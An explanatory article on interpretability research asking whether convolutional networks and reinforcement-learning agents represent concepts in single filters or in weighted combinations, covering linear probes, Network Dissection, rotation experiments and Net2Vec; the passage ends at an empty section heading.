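# Single filters or combinations of filters: how convolutional image classifiers and game-playing agents represent concepts

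## What it means for a convolutional network to hold a concept

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into an output, such as the name of an object or a move in a game, by passing the image through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers. Training then sets the numbers inside them, often millions, so nobody knows in advance what each part of the finished network will respond to. Researchers who examine trained networks often want to know where a human concept such as "dog" or "striped" is represented. Since about 2013 they have disagreed about whether to look for it in a single learned detector or in a weighted combination of many. The argument began with networks that classify photographs and has since moved to networks that play games.

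*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across different contexts, and allows for concepts that have no human name. Testing for a concept requires labelled examples, so in practice a concept is a rule that gives every input a value. For example, the rule might label an image as striped or not striped, or count the rooks left on a chessboard. The rook example comes from *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of work on game-playing networks.

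### Layers, filters and channels

A filter is one learned detector in a convolutional layer, made up of a small block of weights. The network lays this block over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products along with a constant. It then passes the sum through an activation function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the filter's activation at that position.

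The network applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner also responds to one at the bottom right. The map of one filter's activations over all positions is a channel, though many papers also use "channel" for the filter itself, and some call the filter a "unit" or a "neuron". Filters in later layers work the same way but take the previous layer's channels as input instead of the image's colours, so the network can build up from detecting edges to detecting wheels and then bicycles.

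The output of a layer is a block of numbers, one for each combination of position and filter. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network in which a layer about halfway through has 128 filters and a grid of 16 × 16 positions, which makes 32,768 activations. The input image is 64 × 64 pixels, so each grid position lines up with a square of 4 × 4 pixels, although the filter's response also depends on pixels around that square. Deeper layers often have fewer positions and more filters. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the grid shrinks from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 near the end while the number of channels doubles from 1,024 to 2,048.

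There are two natural ways to slice such a block. The values of one filter at all positions form a channel, which a person can view as a small picture. The values of all the filters at one position form a list of 128 numbers, which describes what the layer has detected there. Most of the dispute about concepts is over how to interpret this list.

### A single filter is already a direction

One way to read the list is to give each filter a weight, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results:

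score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈a₁₂₈

The set of weights is called a direction, a term from geometry. A list of 128 activations is a point in a space with 128 axes, one per filter, and the weights define a line through that space along which to measure the point. *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering image classifiers, also uses the word to mean "a linear combination of neurons in a layer".

If one weight is 1 and the other 127 are 0, the score is the activation of one filter. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) treats the choice of a single filter as a special setting of the weights. Both camps therefore describe concepts as directions, but they disagree about whether a concept's direction lies along one filter's axis or between the axes.

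To see why this matters, suppose a layer has only two filters, A and B. A researcher has recorded both filters' activations at six positions, three that show the concept and three that don't.

| Concept | Filter A | Filter B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| present | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| present | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| absent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| absent | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| absent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No threshold on filter A separates the two groups, because A equals 3 in one case where the concept is present and in one where it is absent. Filter B fails for the same reason. A threshold on either filter gets at most four of the six cases right. Requiring both filters to reach at least 1 also fails, because the last row passes that test even though the concept is absent. The sum of the two filters does separate the groups. It is 4 whenever the concept is present and at most 3 when it is absent, so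 a threshold of 3.5 gets all six cases right. Someone who inspected the filters one at a time would wrongly conclude that this layer detects the concept poorly.

A person can find the weights for two filters by eye, but for 128 the usual tool is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a general tool for examining networks. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations and tests it on inputs it has not seen. If the concept is a quantity, such as a distance, the researcher uses a linear regressor instead. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because training a probe does not change the network. The probe's learned weights are a direction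 for the concept.

There is rarely only one such direction. In the table, weights of 1 and 1.2 with a threshold of 4 work just as well as equal weights with a threshold of 3.5.

A probe's user also has to decide which numbers to feed it. A probe on a single position of the maze network's layer needs 128 weights, while a probe on the whole block needs 32,768 and can overfit its training examples far more easily. Probing a whole block can also be impractical in large networks. Alain and Bengio point out that some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 yield a few million numbers per image. One of their remedies is to pool each channel over its positions, which leaves one number per filter. Pooling by averaging is harmless if the concept is "there is a dog somewhere in the picture", but it is a bad choice if the concept is where the dog is, because the average discards most of that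 information.

### Read-out, alignment and use

"The network has the concept of a dog" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Read-out* is the weakest: some direction in the layer separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. A probe tests this directly, though its raw accuracy can flatter. If a concept is absent from 90% of the images, a classifier that always answers "absent" scores 90%. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of networks trained on reward, therefore reports what share of the remaining headroom a probe captures:

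recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the score from always giving the commonest answer. A probe with 95% accuracy on the 90% concept has a recovery of one half. Even a good recovery may owe little to what the network has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training had taken place, and the error fell from 8% to 2% on the strength of the random filters alone. A successful read-out from a trained network means more when the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy.

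*Alignment* concerns whether the concept's direction lies along a single filter's axis or between axes. Suppose an engineer replaces filters A and B with two new ones that output A + B and A − B. Apart from scale, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so a concept that lay midway between the old axes, in the direction A + B, now lies along one of the new ones. The new pair still carries the same information, because the next layer could recover A and B from it and leave the network's output unchanged. A probe would also succeed equally well before and after, so probe accuracy can't settle whether single filters carry concepts.

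*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation for why concepts might line up with the filter axes, even though rotating those axes loses no information. The activation function acts on each filter's sum separately, which distinguishes the filter axes from other directions and may encourage concepts to align with them. The paper adds that this alignment is not guaranteed. A network may also have more concepts to store than it has filters, which encourages concepts to share filters.

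Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether single filters or combinations of filters represent concepts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single filters in the upper layers of image classifiers with random combinations of filters and found no difference in how meaningful they looked. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, challenged that conclusion with a test whose results favoured single filters, while Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters. Researchers who use concept activation vectors define a concept's direction in that space from a set of examples and don't require it to align with any single filter.

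*Use*, the strongest of the three meanings, requires that the network's output depend on the concept. Suppose the next layer computes only A − B from the two filters' activations. A probe can still find the concept along A + B, but adding 1 to both activations moves the layer well along that direction while leaving A − B, and therefore the output, unchanged. This is a simple example of a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes activations inside a running network and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues insist that a probe alone can't replace this step, since a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *When Does Reward Teach State?* also distinguishes the two. The paper uses "recover" to mean only that a linear probe can find the information, and a separate test edits the activations along the probe's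 direction and compares the result with that of a random edit of the same size.

Information that a probe can read from a network can have little effect on what the network does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied networks that steer robot arms according to a written instruction. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In the two networks that they probed, a linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly. In simulation, the same two networks still sent the arm towards the old object in 86.5% and 96.5% of trials. The probe's success is not very surprising, because the researchers took the activations from the part of the network that processes the instruction, which includes the object's name. These networks are also not plain convolutional ones, but the logic of the probe is the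 same, and anyone who had relied on it would have predicted the wrong behaviour in most trials.

### Networks that choose actions

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label in a fixed list. During training, it is given the correct label for every picture. A policy network takes an observation, which may also be a picture, and outputs a probability for each available action. The action changes the environment, which determines the next observation. The network is trained with rewards instead of correct answers, and a reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it. The maze network of Mini and colleagues is typical. Its observation is an image of the maze, its five actions are the four moves and doing nothing, and its only reward in training was 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. It has no memory, so its output depends only on the current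 image. Other policy networks carry activations from one step to the next, so their concepts may reflect something that is no longer on the screen.

Agents have the same kinds of filters, channels and directions as classifiers, and researchers study them with the same probes. They often want to learn something different, though, because an agent (a policy network together with the behaviour it produces) can appear to have a goal, and the reward does not determine which one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for getting a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, competently avoiding the obstacles. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then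 offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

In both cases the agent's behaviour during training fitted more than one goal, so watching it there could not have shown which one it had learned. The new tests still left some doubt, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would also run there. They needed further experiments to favour "move right" over that explanation. This ambiguity is a reason to look inside the network. If a single filter holds the concept that steers the agent, a person can look through 128 channels, notice one that activates at the coin or the wall, and try changing it. If a combination of filters holds the concept, finding it requires labelled examples, so someone must already suspect a goal such as "the right-hand end of the level" before training a probe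 for it.

Some researchers doubt that there is a definite goal to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier was given the networks' raw weights and failed to identify which task each had learned. The paper attributes this failure to networks realising the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment compares weights across separately trained networks, in which corresponding filters may do quite different jobs, whereas the linear probes described here examine the activations of one frozen network. The objection still applies to a hasty reading of probes. A direction that gives the position of the coin is evidence that the agent's network registers the coin, but to call the coin its goal, one would also have to show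 that the agent's actions change accordingly when the activations along that direction are altered.

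## The case for single filters: Network Dissection

Szegedy and colleagues reached their conclusion by finding the images that most strongly activated a single filter and checking whether they had something in common. They then did the same for a random direction, ranking the images by the weighted sum instead of by one filter's activation. They tried this on a network trained to read handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs with five convolutional layers. The top images for random directions seemed to share a theme as clearly as those for single filters. If that is right, being able to name one filter a "dog detector" doesn't make it special, because a person could also name almost any other direction through the layer.

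This comparison relied on human judgement and used only the most strongly activating images, so it did not show how a filter responds to other images. Bau and colleagues replaced it with a measurement, Network Dissection, which scores each filter against a large set of labelled concepts. Researchers can then count the filters in a layer that match a concept and compare that number with the count for random directions.

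### How the method scores a filter

The method needs images with the concepts already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing data sets into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), with 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Objects are the largest category, with 584 labels, and colours the smallest, with 11. (The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.) Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most of the others mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

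The scoring of one filter then goes as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that these activations exceed at 0.5% of positions, counted over the whole data set. Every filter gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge the filter's channel to the size of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid positions with weighted averages of the nearest values.
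4. Mark as active every pixel where the enlarged channel reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the active pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = Σ |active ∩ concept| / Σ |active ∪ concept|

Both sums run over only the images with at least one label from the concept's category, and the division comes after the summing. A texture filter therefore isn't penalized on images where nobody labelled textures. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If it qualifies for several concepts, it takes the label with the highest score. A layer's score is its number of "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one of its filters detects, so ten dog filters add only one to the total.

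### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a filter is active on 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 1,080 pixels, and 80 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,080 − 80 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 80/2,000 = 0.04, exactly at the threshold. With one more shared pixel, the filter would count as a detector, even though 92% of its active pixels lie outside the concept and it misses about 93% of the concept's area.

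That is a weak match, although it is well above chance. If the 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels altogether and the concept covers 0.54% of them. If the active pixels were scattered at random, about 5 would fall on the concept, compared with 80 for this filter. Some of the mismatch comes from the coarse grid of a deep layer, which gives a blurry outline at best when enlarged. So the label does carry information about the filter, but a "dog detector" that only just passes may respond mostly to things other than dogs.

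Many detectors score much higher than this. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the work, reports detectors for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.25 means that 40% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues note that moving the cut-off changes how many filters count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The cut-off is therefore safer for comparing networks than for deciding what any one filter does.

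The 0.5% threshold also limits the score that a filter can get. If a concept covers a share p of the pixels and p is larger than 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/p, reached when the filter is active only inside the concept. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the limit is 0.1. At 12.5% it falls to 0.04, the cutoff for a detector, so a larger concept can't have one. (A filter can beat this limit for categories labelled in only some of the images, if it is unusually active in those images.) The limit applies most directly to colours, because every pixel has one of the eleven colour labels. The average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, which limits its score to 0.055.

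Bau and colleagues deliberately chose a strict threshold. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, more filters received labels for colours, textures and other large regions. In one example, a filter for horses and a filter for paintings both got the label "brown", because both respond weakly to brown things in general. The strict threshold counts only a filter's strongest responses, although the next layer also receives the weaker ones.

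### Whether people accept the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each filter, they showed raters 15 images, highlighting the patches that activated it most, and asked whether a given phrase described most of those patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same kind of images. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as kitchens and coasts.

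| Layer | Filters with an accepted human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do best at conv5, the last convolutional layer, and worst at conv1, where Broden's words for colours and textures fit only a minority of the filters. Both percentages cover only the filters in the second column, so the 71% for conv5 excludes the 62 filters for which raters had accepted no human description. Zhou and colleagues also report that, at conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of human descriptions of the same texture filters.

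Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that raters who look only at strongly activating images cannot catch a label that is too general. Suppose a filter responds only to pets and is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Raters would give the label "animal" full marks because it fits every picture that activates the filter. Its IoU is only 0.5, because it also covers the three animals that leave the filter inactive. The raters therefore judged the labels by a more lenient standard than IoU, which had been used to choose them.

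### The rotation experiment

These results don't yet answer Szegedy and colleagues, because random directions might match just as many concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this on the conv5 layer of the Places205 AlexNet, which has 256 filters. They drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the 256-dimensional activation space without stretching it, and applied it to the 256 activations at each position. Each of the 256 new channels is a random weighted sum of the old ones. They then ran Network Dissection on the new channels just as they had on the original filters.

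The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts appeared in most directions, it should have had about as many, though perhaps for different concepts. Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations, which turn the axes only part of the way to their new positions, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets. One was trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes, and the other on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene categories. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, and it dropped further in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

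Like any rotation of the filter axes, this one loses no information, since multiplying by the matrix Qᵀ undoes it. The algebra also shows why linear probes are unaffected. Take a probe with weights w and a list of activations x. After the rotation the activations are Qx, and a probe with weights Qw gives

(Qw)·(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = wᵀx = w·x

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for any orthogonal Q. For example, let x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), which gives a score of 4. A rotation by 45 degrees turns x into about (2.83, −1.41) and w into (1.41, 0), and the score is still 4. The probe needed both filters before the rotation and needs only one channel after it.

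For every probe on the original layer, there is therefore an equally accurate probe on the rotated layer, and vice versa. An unregularised probe, trained only to fit the labels, will do equally well on both. So will a probe trained with the common penalty on the sum of squared weights, since rotation does not change the length of w. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights can give different results because it favours solutions that use few channels. Network Dissection can detect the difference that probes miss because it tests each axis separately.

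The drop shows that the filter axes of this layer match Broden's concepts far better than typical directions do, which is strong evidence against the 2013 claim as stated. It does not show whether the filter axes are the best directions available, because a random direction in 256 dimensions is a very weak comparison. Such a direction spreads its weight over all the filters, typically about 1/16 on each, so even a perfect dog filter would contribute little to the sum. A concept carried equally by two filters would also be lost under such a rotation, and Network Dissection would have missed it in the original layer too. Zhou and colleagues list among the method's biases that it will not find a group of filters that jointly represent one concept. Testing for such groups requires choosing the weights to fit the concept, as Fong and Vedaldi did in Net2Vec by adapting the same IoU score to weighted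 combinations. The experiment also does not show whether the network needs its labelled filters to classify well. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined that question by switching filters off.

Zhou and colleagues also report a result that may explain why the earlier researchers saw no difference. The best detector of a person's head among the rotated channels had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single filter. Directions can therefore look equally meaningful in a few top images but differ greatly in how well they track a concept in other images.

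### Why the axes matter, and in which layers

Training probably favours the filter axes because of the activation function, which is the reason Elhage and colleagues give. For example, two filters might have sums, before the ReLU, of (2, −2) for one input and (1, −1) for another. The ReLU turns these into (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the next layer can tell the inputs apart. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first would make them about (0, −2.83) and (0, −1.41). The ReLU would then turn both into (0, 0), and no later layer could tell the inputs apart.

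Retraining experiments support this. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last pooling layer, which comes after the activation function, and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy on Places365 was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, instead rotated the sums before the activation function in a small convolutional classifier. They froze the rotated layer, retrained the later ones, and then repeated this with the next layer. Accuracy fell badly, about as far as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

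Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that a change made before a ReLU can be undone by a linear step afterwards only if it consists of reordering the filters, multiplying each by a positive number, or both. These changes leave the axes in place. They then repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of filters with labels, as it had in AlexNet. The number did not fall in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, measured at the outputs of those blocks. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function at that point.

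The second and third networks started with far fewer labelled channels, so they had fewer to lose. Even so, the results make it risky to extend the AlexNet finding to other layers or other convolutional networks. Whether single channels deserve special attention depends partly on whether an activation function acts on each one separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same explanation with experiments on activation functions designed to favour a different set of axes. The activations clustered around those axes instead of the usual ones.

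Bau and colleagues favoured the hypothesis that learning "converges to a special basis", meaning a particular set of axes. Later work does not support so strong a claim. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched each filter in one with its closest counterpart in the other. For all but the narrowest networks, the trained pairs matched less well than pairs of untrained networks. Bau and colleagues did find that AlexNets trained from different starting weights have similar numbers of detectors. The number of concepts that line up with filters may therefore be reproducible even though the filters themselves differ between training runs.

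### What changes the number of detectors

Network Dissection also let researchers compare image classifiers by their number of unique detectors, usually in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. They concede that the count may favour large networks. When they divided it by the number of filters in the layer, VGG ranked first.

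The training task matters at least as much. Networks trained on scenes have more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. Bau and colleagues also examined AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to put the pieces of a scrambled image back in order or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as an input. Another network, which Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions, developed many object detectors. Filters seem to match concepts that help with the task, so a network trained for a different purpose may have few filters that match a list of everyday objects.

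Widening a layer can produce more concept detectors, but only up to a point. Bau and colleagues tripled the filters in AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 and replaced the layers above it with a simpler read-out. Accuracy on Places365 barely changed, but many more unique detectors appeared. Increasing the number of filters to 1,024 and 2,048 added few new concepts. Either AlexNet can separate only a limited number of concepts, or only a limited number are useful for classifying scenes.

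Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly cut the number of detectors. This common technique rescales each filter's activations during training to keep them in a steady range. Bau and colleagues suggest that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, with an effect like that of their random rotations. Their explanation is a guess and may not hold generally, because batch normalisation rescales each filter separately and does not itself mix filters. ResNet also uses it throughout and still had the most unique detectors of all the networks, though it has many more filters. A safer conclusion is that two networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how many of their filters have a recognisable meaning.

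A filter's label can also change as training continues. Zhou and colleagues followed two filters that first detected roads; one later detected cars and the other aeroplanes. They also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. Of its 256 conv5 filters, 139 kept their concept. One that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. For most of the filters that changed, the old and new concepts had some visual similarity, such as shape, texture or colour, which suggests that the label "dog" had described only part of what the filter responded to.

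### Later methods for labelling filters

Network Dissection can only label a filter with a concept from the Broden data set. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept that Broden lacks, and a filter for one specific kind of chair leg would score poorly on "chair". Much of the later work widens the vocabulary. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the progression from Network Dissection to labels that combine several concepts with logical operators, such as "water OR river", and then to automatic labelling with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP removes the need for hand-drawn masks. A further step is to describe one filter by a weighted combination of concepts. This is the reverse of a linear probe, which describes one concept by a weighted combination of filters.

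IoU is still in use after these changes, and it has done fairly well in tests. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses it to find the best logical label for a filter. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels with two checks. One check removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds enough false ones to double their number. A sound score should fall in both cases, and IoU was one of five that passed. In a further test on units whose meaning was already known, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, IoU scored 0.81 on average at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Plain correlation between activations and labels scored 0.88. They think correlation did better because IoU requires turning activations into "active" and "inactive", which discards information, and because no single threshold suits every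 unit. These results support using IoU to rank labels, but they don't show that an IoU of 0.04 is high enough to trust a label.

Newer methods also test proposed labels on new images, which exposes some of the weaker ones. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units in a late layer of a scene classifier and confirmed labels for 32 of them. It confirmed a label if at least 80% of new images of the concept activated the unit. One unit with the confirmed label "snowy mountain" was activated by 95% of new images of snowy mountains, but also by about 53% of images without them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also checks its labels, and on a ResNet-50 they matched the units' actual responses better than labels from Network Dissection or the CLIP-based method did.

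Some researchers no longer label single filters. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection is limited to single filters and the concepts labelled in Broden, and that matching a labelled concept is not the same as making sense to a person. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and tested whether people could understand those directions. In one task, participants studied examples of what activates a direction and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used network of similar size trained without labels.

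Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better on a new classification task. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between how well people understood a network's directions and how well it performed, but they compared only six networks, all of them transformers rather than convolutional networks.

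## The case for combinations of filters: Net2Vec

Network Dissection scores filters one at a time, so it misses any concept that several filters carry jointly. Fong and Vedaldi designed Net2Vec to find such concepts. They start from a counting argument. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, while Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts, and a network may need a great many concepts to interpret a cluttered photograph. If each filter carried one concept, most concepts would have no filter. The network must therefore represent at least some of them by combinations. (Superposition, the storing of more features than there are filters, is a later development of the same idea.)

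The argument is suggestive, but it depends on how many concepts the network needs. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has no obvious use for every concept that people have labelled, and it can spread the useful ones over several layers. The argument also does not show how many filters each combination needs. With 256 filters there are 32,640 possible pairs, so two filters per concept could be sufficient. Fong and Vedaldi therefore measured whether one filter is enough to recognise a concept, and whether a filter serves only one concept.

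### Two ways to weight the filters

Net2Vec freezes a trained network and learns one weight per filter for each concept. The segmentation version marks the pixels that belong to the concept, and the classification version predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image.

For segmentation, each filter k has a threshold Tₖ, which its activations exceed at 0.5% of positions over the whole data set, as in Network Dissection. The prediction at one position is

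M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ] )

where Aₖ is the filter's activation there, 1[…] equals 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as part of the concept if M is above one half, which happens when the sum is positive. With 256 filters, an average of only 1.28 pass their thresholds at any position, so the sum usually has very few terms.

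For classification, Fong and Vedaldi average each channel over all its positions to get one number āₖ per filter. The predicted probability that the image contains the concept is

f = σ( b + Σₖ wₖāₖ )

where b is a learned constant. They balance the test images, so guessing scores 50%.

The classification weights are a direction in the layer's raw activations, but the segmentation weights are not, because they apply to thresholded activations. Averaging is linear, so averaging the activations and then weighting them gives the same result as weighting them at every position and then averaging. Thresholding is not linear. If a filter's threshold is 5, activations of 6 and 60 contribute the same amount, and an activation of 4 contributes nothing. A classifier that uses all the filters would do equally well on a randomly rotated layer, as other linear probes would, so its accuracy carries no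 information about the filter axes. The segmentation score does depend on the axes, because each threshold applies to one filter. Some later work that uses the method, including *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025), drops the thresholds, which makes the segmentation weights a direction in the raw activations too.

Net2Vec trains the segmentation weights for "dog" only on images that contain a dog, and tests them only on such images. The weights are therefore never penalised for marking cats in pictures without dogs. The resulting vector separates dogs from whatever usually surrounds them, which is easier than separating dogs from everything else.

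To test smaller groups of filters, Fong and Vedaldi borrowed a procedure from Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*:

1. Learn weights for all the filters in the layer.
2. Rank the filters by the absolute size of their weights.
3. Keep the top F filters and learn new weights for those alone.

The relearning matters because a filter's best weight depends on which other filters are available. In classification, the single filter used for comparison is the F = 1 case, so it is the filter with the largest weight in the full combination, and another filter might do better alone. The segmentation comparison is fairer because it uses the filter with the highest IoU on the training images.

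### How much the combinations help

The table shows how often the full combination did at least as well as the single filter on images held out from training. The network is an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Segmentation covers the 682 concepts with pixel labels, and classification covers 1,189.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
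| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a combination can always imitate a single filter by setting the other weights to zero. With perfect training, it could never do worse on the training images. The exceptions come mostly from too little data or poor training. Of the 133 exceptions in conv5 classification, 103 were concepts with at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. In segmentation, the exceptions were mostly concepts with 10 to 100 training images, or objects that cover less than 1% of the picture and almost vanish on a deep layer's coarse grid. The loss function may also have contributed. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) notes that this loss only resembles the standard cross-entropy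 loss, so training can settle on poor weights.

The size of the gain is better evidence. In segmentation, combinations scored 2 to 4 times as high as single filters in networks trained with human labels, and 5 to 6 times as high in self-supervised networks, which learn without them. Fong and Vedaldi infer that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that such networks have few object detectors. But a network whose single filters score very poorly can show a large gain even if its combinations are mediocre.

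Part of the gain probably comes from the threshold, which limits a single filter's IoU for any concept that covers as large an area as a colour. The limit affects combinations much less, since 16 filters can cover up to 8% of all positions and 128 filters up to 64%. Colours are among the concepts for which combinations helped a lot, by up to four times, but this gain is little evidence of how the network represents colour.

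### How many filters a concept needs

In conv5 segmentation, performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories levelled off by about 50 filters, though scenes needed only about 15. The high figure for colours is probably largely due to the threshold. For parts and materials, performance fell when more than 8 filters were available. Extra filters can't remove information, so the fall must come from the training, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute it to unstable learning. The peak at 8 therefore shows where this training method stopped benefiting from more filters, which may not be the number of filters that carry useful information.

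Agrawal and colleagues had already found large differences between concepts. They were looking for "grandmother cells", a term from neuroscience for a cell that responds only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. By their standard, a cat filter should respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They measured how well each conv5 filter of an AlexNet picked out each of 20 object classes, and found filters that came close for only a few of them, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They then counted how many filters a linear classifier needed to reach a given share of its performance with all 256. Some of their results for the network before any further training on these classes were:

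| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| dog | 2 | 30 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| cow | 15 | 100 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

Whether "dog" needs two filters or thirty depends on how much performance is required. One or two filters are nearly enough to reach half of full performance for people, cats and dogs, but if the target is 90%, all seven concepts count as distributed. Much of the disagreement between Network Dissection and Net2Vec is about where to set the threshold. An IoU of 0.04 is enough to call a filter a dog detector, even if most of the available information about dogs is in other filters.

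### Shared filters and missed images

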